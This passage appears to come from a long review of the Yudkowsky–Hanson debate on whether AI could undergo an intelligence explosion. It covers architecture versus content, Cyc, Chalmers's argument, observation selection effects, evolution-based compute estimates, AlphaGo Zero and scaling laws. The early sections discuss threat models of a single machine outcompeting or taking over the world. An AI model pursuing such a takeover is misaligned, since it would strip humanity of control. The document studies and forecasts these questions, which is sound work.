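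The story also makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. But Newton's theory and Einstein's predict almost exactly the same fall, so the frames could not show which was right. More intelligence may produce better hypotheses from the same data, but it cannot replace a missing experiment. The people in the story also begin with centuries of mathematics and physics, or what Hanson calls content, which help them interpret the new data.

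### Ten insights, or one or two

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky argued that the brain could not be very complicated. He said that the human genome has about 30,000 genes for the whole body (the current count is closer to 20,000) and that anatomists distinguish 52 areas on each side of the cortex. He considered the brain simpler than Windows Vista, though far better at using its complexity.

To estimate how many discoveries were still missing, he used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes as an example of a typical large insight. He then compared what a reference encyclopedia of cognitive science could explain with what it could not, and guessed that about ten more insights of that size remained (p. 445). He ruled out both one and a thousand, and thought a hundred unlikely.

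On page 450, Hanson said that a single machine could outcompete the world only if it had many powerful insights into architecture, and Yudkowsky replied that "you just need one or two". The ten insights were those people would need to build a mind comparable to a human's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, treats the two numbers as versions of the same estimate, although they concern different questions.

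He offered no calculation for either number, and a design that is short to write down can still be hard to find.

On page 355, Hanson imagined twenty insights that each make a system twice as effective, for a total gain of about a million. He thought this was far less than the roughly twenty orders of magnitude a machine would have to grow to go from insignificance to taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that two to six orders of magnitude would take an AI from a critical point to advanced nanotechnology, which would supply the rest of the growth. If each insight doubles the machine's power, Hanson's figure requires about 66 insights, and Yudkowsky's requires between seven and twenty.

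Hanson had several reasons to think that powerful insights are rare. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, as with locomotives, which became faster and more efficient in little steps. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher, and older colleagues told him that supposedly new architectures were usually rearrangements of old ones. On page 497 he wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". He gave much of the credit for the recent ones to combining many small contributions, as in IBM's Watson, which had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

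This is good evidence about how technologies usually improve, but weaker evidence about a technology that did not yet work, since a missing insight could have been why AI was progressing slowly. Hanson kept his position in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. In the passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, the scenario Hanson doubts still begins with a small team that finds one big innovation in AI architecture.

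### Building a mind without understanding it

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, from December 2008, Yudkowsky criticized people who hoped to build AI without first understanding intelligence. He recalled an enthusiast who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that people's ignorance of a network cannot be what makes it work. He listed five plans that he thought shared this attitude:

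- buy a computer that performs as many operations per second as the brain, and run the most advanced neural networks on it;
- wait for the internet to become complex enough to think;
- enter a huge number of commonsense facts into a computer;
- scan a human brain and duplicate its parts;
- use enormous computing power to evolve an AI.

Copying the brain would work eventually, he wrote, and so would evolution, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say the same of neural networks on a very large computer. His objection to copying was that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. The concept of lift shows how something unlike a bird can fly. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorized what acids do and had no idea how much easier understanding chemistry would make their work.

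Insight often makes engineering easier, but it doesn't always come first. Engineers built steam engines for about a century before physicists began to develop thermodynamics. The feasibility claim also counts against Yudkowsky, since natural selection produced minds without understanding anything. It is harder to answer his other objection, that someone who builds a mind without understanding it cannot predict what it will do, even if it works.

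Hanson replied on page 351 that some systems are "a mass of details", and that nobody can master such a system without mastering the details. Yudkowsky said that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and only then whether anyone is likely to find them soon.

### Architecture against content

Hanson used "architecture" to mean the most important and least modular features of a system, and "content" to mean its many small, modular ones. In a mind, architecture is roughly the general design, and content is the accumulated knowledge and skills.

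Yudkowsky's main evidence that architecture matters was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have almost the same areas, and he thought five million years was too short for complex new machinery to evolve, yet only humans have science. He concluded on page 448 that humans outcompete other animals "by virtue of architecture", which lets them produce content much faster. He cited Kanzi, a bonobo he called a chimpanzee, who picked up symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi learned a remarkable amount but did not go on to do science.

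Hanson attributed the same facts to culture. Once language let people pass on what they learned, knowledge could accumulate, and a modest difference between species could grow into an enormous one. He imagined a group of people with better-designed brains living alone in a forest (p. 449). He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them because they would lack its vast store of knowledge.

The thought experiment depends on their isolation, since newcomers with access to a library might catch up quickly. Yudkowsky expected an AI to catch up by absorbing the internet. Hanson doubted that architecture alone would make this possible. He had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby doesn't do something similar. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which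 patterns to look for, and that parents direct their attention and tell them things.

Part of this disagreement was about words. Hanson counted inherited expectations about patterns as content, while Yudkowsky treated some of them as part of the initial design. At Jane Street, Hanson acknowledged that Yudkowsky might use "architecture" for much of what Hanson called "content". But they also disagreed about whether a few general principles could replace a million separate pieces.

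Hanson compared a mind to a city. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, largely because of how the city brings people together. Its layout mostly reflects older technology, and nobody fully understands why it works so well. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a machine with a particular function.

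The city comparison is persuasive about systems with many interdependent parts, but it doesn't account for copying. Although a new city can't copy New York's inhabitants, a new mind might be able to read what older minds have written.

Hanson also doubted that intelligence is a single thing that a designer can increase. On page 487 he compared it to the "betterness" of New York, which is better than many cities in thousands of small ways but has no one part that contains the betterness. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Hanson replied that this correlation could have other causes, such as smart people marrying each other or differences in brain chemistry that affect every task. The correlation also describes differences among people whose brains share a basic design, so it is weak evidence of what a different design could do.

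The audience voted on whether the first groups to benefit from an intelligence explosion would dominate more than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky's side led 45 to 40 before the debate, but Hanson's led 33 to 32 afterward, when twenty fewer people took a side.

### Cyc

Cyc, a database of commonsense knowledge, was a practical test case for the argument about content. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, after his work on Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but its progress had slowed and stopped. Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. His solution was to have people enter facts by hand, in a formal language, until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself.

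Hanson found this reasonable. On page 227 he praised the database's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought. He conceded that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky thought that almost everything in Cyc was "fake knowledge". On page 228 he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to test what the program could still do. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. In Cyc, a statement that Paris is the capital of France would become something like "G17 is the G42 of G90", and he expected little to survive beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that scrambling every word people hear and say would ruin their conversation too. But people could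 learn the new words by seeing what they refer to, which Cyc could not do because it had no senses.

By 2011 Yudkowsky counted Cyc's failure to take off as growing evidence against Lenat's theory. Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough, and he later allowed that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or stored it in the wrong format. With so many possible excuses, the theory is hard to refute. But Cyc tested only one way of supplying knowledge, and minds might need a vast amount of it even if typing it in is hopeless.

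### What each view implied about later AI

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges such predictions by which man's followers would have been more surprised by later events. The table lists what each man's followers should have expected, with page numbers from the collected debate. One side could be right on some rows and wrong on others, since a mind with a simple design might still need an enormous amount of knowledge.

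| | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the largest gains | A few deep insights into architecture (pp. 406, 445) | Many small improvements, more content and cheaper hardware (pp. 496–498) |
| Computing power | A desktop computer might be enough for a human-level mind (p. 257) | Old methods succeed as computing gets cheaper (p. 497) |
| Human knowledge | A good learner needs little at first and absorbs the rest quickly (pp. 402, 454) | Machines must inherit a vast amount of it (pp. 342, 443) |
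| Relations between projects | Separate designs that share little (p. 441) | Common standards and shared improvements (pp. 341, 355) |
| Approach to human level | The first prototype that really works has a large advantage (p. 491) | Abilities accumulate gradually, with no single decisive innovation (p. 456) |

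## Attempts to make the argument rigorous, 2010 to 2021

In the 2008 debate, both men spread their premises over dozens of posts. From 2010, philosophers and AI researchers tried to write out the full argument so that critics could see which step to deny. Their work showed that even the feasibility claim, which seemed the safest of the four, depends on an assumption about luck.

### Chalmers's two premises

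The Australian philosopher David Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the evolutionary argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban.

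The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Chalmers supported it with the speed claim that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do the same job much faster. He listed the objections that evolution might have needed supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. He answered them by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to defend, but someone who thinks humanity was a fluke can now deny the first.

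Chalmers defended the headroom claim without relying on evolution's weakness. He argued that people can usually improve a working method of building minds, whether programming, machine learning or artificial evolution. The main exception is copying a human brain, because a more exact copy is no smarter. He restated the recursion claim as the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the case for an intelligence explosion. He wrote that it might fail if more intelligent systems turned out not to be better designers. But it only has to hold for enough steps to get far beyond human intelligence.

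### Was Earth lucky?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took up the question of luck in 2012. Shulman and Bostrom found two different arguments in Chalmers's short version. One is about how difficult the problem is:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
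3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The other argument shares the first two premises, but its next premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search by brute force, breeding programs instead of animals.

Inferring what engineers can do from what evolution did requires some optimism about engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this optimism needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. A reader who is optimistic enough doesn't need the argument, because they already expect engineers to solve problems that a blind search can't solve.

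The step from "evolution did it" to "it is not hard for evolution" has a deeper problem, which philosophers call an observation selection effect. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The only beings who can ask how hard it was live on the planets where it happened, so they would all see that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if nearly every planet with life produced intelligence.

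Philosophers disagree about what such beings should conclude, but two rules have the most support. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of your kind who actually exist. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more such observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the rules with a coin toss that creates either ten people or a thousand. To apply the same numbers to planets, suppose 1,000 planets have life, and you think it equally likely that all of them or only ten produce a civilization.

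| Way of reasoning | Chance that all 1,000 succeed | Chance that only ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering your own existence | 50% | 50% |
| Self-Sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Self-Indication | 99% | 1% |

Under Self-Sampling, the odds don't change, since every observer in either world lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. Under Self-Indication, the odds become 100 to 1 in favor of the first world, because it has a hundred times as many civilizations. Treating Earth as a planet picked at random, before checking whether anyone lived there, also gives the first world a probability of 99 percent. People who find the evolutionary argument obvious probably treat Earth this way without noticing.

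Self-Indication supports the argument, but perhaps too strongly. Even if the biological evidence favored the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of the rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is easier to evolve than that. Followers who give any probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like themselves must also become certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom thought many readers would object to drawing such strong conclusions from so little evidence, and they looked for evidence that also counts under Self-Sampling.

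Shulman and Bostrom found evidence in other animals about how easily intelligence evolves. Our existence guarantees that every step toward humans happened once, but not that anything similar happened on other branches. Moravec had emphasized the octopus, whose last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows have been separate from our line for about 300 million years, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. Elephants, separate for about 100 million years, also use tools. So getting from a very simple nervous system to this kind of intelligence was probably not a fluke.

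In slides on the same argument, Shulman listed three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, or it may be a hard step up from crows and chimpanzees. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had, by great luck, a brain that was unusually easy to extend, in which case all these animals benefited from the same luck. We can infer little from the lack of another living species at our level, because the first species to reach it would probably crowd out its rivals.

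The timing of evolution also counts as evidence. Call a step hard if evolution would need, on average, longer than the planet stays habitable to take it. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion of them remain, then the share of successful planets that succeed as early as ours did is

(4.4 / 5.5)^n

The probability is 21 percent for seven hard steps, a figure Hanson had calculated in 1998, and about one in 70,000 for fifty. The evidence therefore fits a history with a handful of hard steps, but not one with dozens.

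Hanson compared evolution's hard steps to picking five locks in an hour, when we hear only about the people who succeed. A lock that normally takes a hundred hours and one that normally takes a million years will both seem to have taken 12 to 18 minutes, since nobody who spent longer on either had time for the rest. Hard steps should likewise appear spread out over Earth's history, however hard they were. Shulman and Bostrom inferred that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

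Yudkowsky went further and argued that the last few million years are too short for even one lucky break. That follows if only apes could have taken the step to human-level intelligence. If crows, elephants and octopuses were also candidates, evolution had much longer to produce it, and a lucky break could still explain why it happened in our lineage.

He also doubted that bad odds for evolution would hold engineers back for long. Even if it took a fluke to produce a mouse, researchers still have mice to study and copy. This is a good answer, but his suggestion that a problem can't be very hard in an absolute sense if evolution solved it in 10^100 tries is less persuasive. On the third switch panel, where only one setting scores, the engineer does about as badly as the mindless searcher.

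### Reinvested intelligence and the growth of hominid brains

Chalmers's proportionality thesis leaves open how large the gains would be. Yudkowsky made this the central question of his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for the additional intelligence an AI gains by using its existing intelligence to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms.

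He started with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

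Yudkowsky described three futures in these terms. If k for machine intelligence is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress fizzles. If k is slightly above 1, growth is exponential but manageable, as in the world economy. This is roughly how he understood Hanson's view. If k is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, there is an explosion. The speed of reinvestment matters as much as k. An AI might rewrite its code within hours, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

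His evidence for the explosive case came mostly from human evolution. Announcing the report online, Yudkowsky, in *New report*, picked out one inference as an idea readers wouldn't have met before. It runs as follows:

1. Selection tends to spend an animal's energy where it adds most to reproduction. In a species near equilibrium, a little extra energy is worth about as much in the brain as in the immune system.
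2. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If further thinking is worth little, selection should shrink the brain and spend the saving elsewhere.
3. Hominid brains grew instead. By Yudkowsky's figure, ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.
4. So additional brain tissue must have become more valuable, presumably because better wiring got more out of it.

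Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps can increase total spending on lighting because light becomes so cheap that people use far more of it.

Fourfold brain growth is compatible with strongly diminishing returns on hardware, as a simple model shows. In the model, a brain of size B with wiring of quality q has a gross benefit of 2q√B, and its net benefit is that amount minus B. The net benefit is greatest when B equals q², so doubling the quality of the wiring quadruples the best size. Yet returns on size always diminish, since quadrupling a brain without rewiring it only doubles the gross benefit. Yudkowsky agreed that the evidence establishes "very little quantitatively". He used it against a stronger claim, that every gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in computing power.

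The last step, qualified by "presumably", does not rule out other explanations. Larger brains also become worthwhile when energy is easier to get, as may have happened when hominids began eating more meat and cooking their food. The same thinking may also become more useful, for example once there are rivals to outwit and a language to do it with. Hominid brains could have grown for these reasons with hardly any change in wiring.

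Another difficulty is that selection favors whatever produces more offspring. If people prefer the wittiest available mate, someone slightly wittier than their rivals may have far more children, but being slightly better at science brings no such advantage. Yudkowsky conceded that any such runaway selection should lower estimates of what an AI would gain. He also noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and that many people are born safely with larger than average heads. He inferred that selection for brain size has been weak in very recent evolution, and that returns may have leveled off.

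The report also gives two explanations of what changed between early hominids and humans, and they seem to conflict. Yudkowsky credits most of the difference to better algorithms, arguing that evolution would have needed much less time if it had only enlarged the brain. Elsewhere he repeats his 2008 point that evolution had too little time to build complex new machinery, and says that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. Both explanations can be true if small changes in wiring had large effects, but he then needs some account of which changes those were, and nobody had one.

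### Did the later steps get harder?

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the steps toward humans did not get much harder, assuming that selection had been roughly constant. In 2013, he accepted that selection on brains had almost certainly increased, but he still saw no sign of sharply diminishing returns in the record. By his dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million from there to modern humans, while brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising rate.

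He based his new defense on the formulas for how a gene spreads. If each new mutation had helped only a thousandth as much as the one before, evolution would have nearly stopped. A mutation with a thousandth of the 3 percent advantage in his 2007 example has only a 0.006 percent chance of spreading, and takes 19 million years to spread instead of 19,000. The later mutations must therefore have continued to give substantial advantages.

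But the formulas set a minimum for a mutation's advantage in offspring, not for the intelligence it adds. If competition made each unit of intelligence yield ten times as many extra offspring, a mutation could add a tenth as much intelligence and spread just as fast. How much harder the steps became therefore depends on how much the number of extra offspring per unit of intelligence changed, which fossils don't record.

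Yudkowsky also considered an objection close to Hanson's argument from culture, that humanity's success was a one-time gain from crossing the threshold at which knowledge accumulates. Suppose a population's achievements depend on its size multiplied by the share of its knowledge that members pass on. A hundred million animals that pass on nothing score zero, while a hundred million that pass on 1 percent score a million. A thousand machines that communicate perfectly score only a thousand. Getting from zero to 1 percent would then matter far more than anything a few such machines could add.

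He replied that a species as young as ours is unlikely to be 99 percent of the way past such a threshold, and may be 10 percent or 0.03 percent past it. He was also skeptical that we have passed every important threshold, since people can't rewrite their own code or expand onto new hardware. There is therefore probably room for improvement, though the percentages are only illustrations. He admitted that claims about one-time gains are hard to test against growth records.

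He also drew a prediction about engineering from this history. If people took eighty years to build an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*, because evolution had spent vastly longer on everything before *Homo erectus* than on what came after. He allowed that the prediction might fail if engineers matched *Homo erectus* on many tasks by methods that do not generalize, as they already had in chess.

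### The stupidest species that could do it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the headroom claim its most quoted form. He wrote that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He added that humans fill that role because they got there first, not because they are especially well suited to it.

Yudkowsky had already argued that we are unlikely to be at the maximum possible intelligence. Bostrom's remark gives a reason to expect that we are near the minimum needed for civilization, and it requires only that evolution be slow, not that it be a bad designer. Hominid brains took millions of years to grow, but only about 12,000 years separate the first farms from the first computers. If a civilization starts soon after some species becomes capable of it, there is no time for evolution to make that species much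 smarter first.

The argument does require that a lack of intelligence was what delayed civilization. People anatomically much like us lived for nearly 300,000 years without farming. If they were already intelligent enough, something else caused the delay, such as an unfavorable climate, small populations or the slow growth of knowledge that Hanson emphasized. Humans could then have crossed the intelligence threshold well before they built civilizations. Still, 300,000 years is only a twentieth of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so on an evolutionary scale we probably did cross it recently.

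One example can't show that humans are the "stupidest possible" species capable of civilization, because a duller species on another planet might also manage it. The remark also places humans near the minimum intelligence for civilization without indicating where the maximum is.

### Adding up evolution's computation

If nobody can find a clever way to build a mind, could engineers simply rerun evolution on a computer? To find out what that would cost, Shulman and Bostrom estimated the number of neurons in the world and the work needed to simulate them:

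1. There are about 10^19 insects. At 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons.
2. Other animals might raise the total tenfold, to 10^25.
3. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation has to run 10^9 times faster than life.
4. Simulating a neuron takes between 1 and 10^10 operations per second of its life, depending on the detail.

Multiplying these estimates gives 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second for a year. Shulman and Bostrom printed the lower figure as 10^31, a thousand times less than their inputs imply. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, reached 10^16. Computing power was then growing tenfold every 6.7 years, so closing the gap would have taken roughly 120 to 190 years.

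Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar calculation for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. ("TAI" is transformative AI.) She started from nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that their brains together do about as much computing as those of the largest-brained animals. With about 10^21 worms performing 10^4 operations a second each, over the 10^16 seconds or so since the first neurons, the total is

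10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds, and a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds. Converted to totals, the two estimates compare like this:

| Estimate | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, simplest neurons | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 |
| Cotra, central estimate | 10^41 |

Cotra's estimate nearly matches the low end of the earlier one. The high end is ten billion times larger only because it assumes a more detailed model of each neuron.

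Engineers would not have to repeat evolution's waste. They could select for intelligence alone, skip the long contest between immune systems and parasites, and avoid retrying mutations that are always lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, since the K computer could have finished the least demanding simulation in about three seconds with the largest reduction but would have needed some ten trillion years with the smallest.

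The totals may also be too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra counted the computation done by animals' neurons but not the computation needed to simulate their physical environment. Shulman and Bostrom had expected a simple artificial environment to work better than a copy of nature, but nobody knows how simple it could be. The totals could also be too low if Earth was lucky. If only one living planet in a million produces intelligence, a blind search would need, on average, a million Earths' worth of evolution, or 10^47 operations.

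Cotra was skeptical of this "evolution anchor", which assumes that human designers have hardly improved on simulating natural selection from a primitive starting point. It was one of six comparisons in her report. The others used the size of the genome, the computing done in one human lifetime, and three versions of a brain-sized neural network. Together, the six gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander.

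Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that different processes use resources in different ways, so the amount one consumed is a poor guide to what another will need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Alexander described the difference as scientists trying to work things out in a laboratory versus nematodes eating each other. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. Alexander later agreed in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a forecast centered on the 2050s was no longer plausible, although he found that most of her disputed assumptions had held up.

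Her defenders replied that the evolution anchor was meant as an upper limit on the computation needed, since repeating evolution should work if nothing cleverer does. Even that limit assumes that the environment takes little computation to simulate and that evolution on Earth wasn't lucky, and it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main point. Suppose a thief opens a lock with six ten-digit dials after half a million blind guesses. If each dial clicks softly at the right digit, a locksmith who notices the clicks needs at most sixty tries. If the dials are silent, the locksmith has to guess like the thief. The thief's half million guesses are consistent with either lock, so they can't be used to infer how many tries the locksmith would need.

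## What deep learning did to the debate's predictions, 2012 to 2023

In 2008 Yudkowsky listed plans of people who hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, including running neural networks on a very large computer. Hanson had more hope for brain emulation and for large collections of knowledge. Since 2012, most progress in AI has come from the neural network plan on Yudkowsky's list, in the form of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Its results gave later writers evidence for judging the debate.

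### How gradient descent differs from mutation

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". It contains adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. During training, a program compares the outputs with the right answers and sums up the errors in a single number, the loss. It then changes every parameter slightly to lower the loss:

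new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how fast the loss would rise if only that parameter increased. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If one parameter has a slope of −3 and another a slope of +2, a learning rate of 0.01 raises the first by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.02. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, which takes only about twice as much computation as producing an output.

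Mutation changes genes without information about which direction would help. In a network with 60 million parameters, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. A small random step, reversed if the opposite step is better, lowers the loss on average by only about a ten-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length. A population of animals does better because it tests many variants at once and sex combines the good ones, but when an animal dies, selection doesn't identify which of its genes were at fault.

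Gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection. On the second switch panel, where changing one switch of a pair loses a point, gradient descent would never leave the starting position, even if the switches were dials that could turn gradually. But large networks get stuck less often than researchers once feared, because with millions of parameters, some small change to them usually still lowers the loss.

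The speed claim was based on a comparison between natural selection and an engineer who designs each part on purpose. In deep learning, engineers design the network and choose the data, but a fast, mindless search sets the network's weights.

### AlexNet: an old method on faster chips

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet competition, AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right category for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

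Most of the design was old. Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed a network of this general type in 1980, and researchers had been training such networks by gradient descent since the late 1980s. Krizhevsky and colleagues used artificial neurons that learn faster and a new way to stop the network from memorizing its examples. They also wrote efficient code for graphics processors, which are chips made for video games, and trained the network on two of them in less than a week.

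This fits Hanson's remark a year earlier that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. The result also depended on human-made content, since people had labeled every photograph.

### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's best evidence came in October 2017 from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before, after learning partly from human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and knew only the rules. It learned in a loop:

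1. For each position, a single neural network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, and usually settles on a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its forecasts come closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

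After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had nearly the same design but was first trained on human games.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught version did, but the self-taught version was beating it within 24 hours. Changes to the architecture also improved play, even with the training games held fixed. A newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 percent of the time.

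The three days involved a great deal of computing. If a game lasts about 200 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds, 4.9 million games amount to some 12 years of play, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once. Accounts of AlphaGo Zero often mention four specialized chips, but those were only the ones it used to play a match. Even so, that was fewer than the 48 such chips AlphaGo had needed to play Lee. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited the program's growing efficiency to better hardware and, more recently, to better algorithms.

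*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero's success favored Yudkowsky's side. In his view, centuries of human Go knowledge were the kind of content Hanson had emphasized, and the program improved by discarding all of it. He summed up his position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He also noted that one laboratory with a simple design had pulled far ahead without using components from a wider market. In two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without the kind of self-improvement he had predicted. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against such speed, because reality had turned out to be more extreme than his own position.

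Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. He expected Hanson's defenders to fall back on the idea that many facts about the real world are hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks. He suggested watching for evidence against that idea.

Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for simple tools with superhuman performance on particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting statistical models, which computers had long done better than people. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He accepted that architecture can matter a lot for a tool of this kind, but he thought that broad abilities would require complicated combinations of many tools. He wrote that the best evidence would be how complex broadly capable systems turned out to be. He also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries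 at past rates of progress.

Later results gave each of them some support. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and its Japanese relative shogi, again starting from only the rules, so the learning method was general. But each trained network was as narrow as Hanson had said. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

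Self-taught skill also had gaps. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a strong Go program trained mainly by self-play, with an encircling tactic that a human expert would probably have noticed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* adds that agents for the more complicated video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started. This is true of DeepMind's StarCraft agent, but OpenAI's Dota 2 agent began with random play. People did script some of its decisions and reward it for intermediate goals.

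### "The Bitter Lesson", scaling laws and GPT-3

Richard Sutton, who helped found the study of how systems learn from rewards (reinforcement learning), argued more broadly in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, methods that make use of growing computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had first tried to program in what experts know. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and search and learning on faster computers produced better results.

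Sutton's essay counts against both Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc, the database of hand-entered facts, and Yudkowsky's expectation that progress would come from understanding how minds work. But Sutton objected only to knowledge that engineers build in, not to knowledge that a system learns from human writing.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned almost entirely from human writing. It was a Transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and it was trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without further training.

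OpenAI had reason to expect that a larger model would work better. Earlier that year Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a Transformer's loss falls smoothly as its size, data and computation grow. For a computing budget C, spent in the best way,

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

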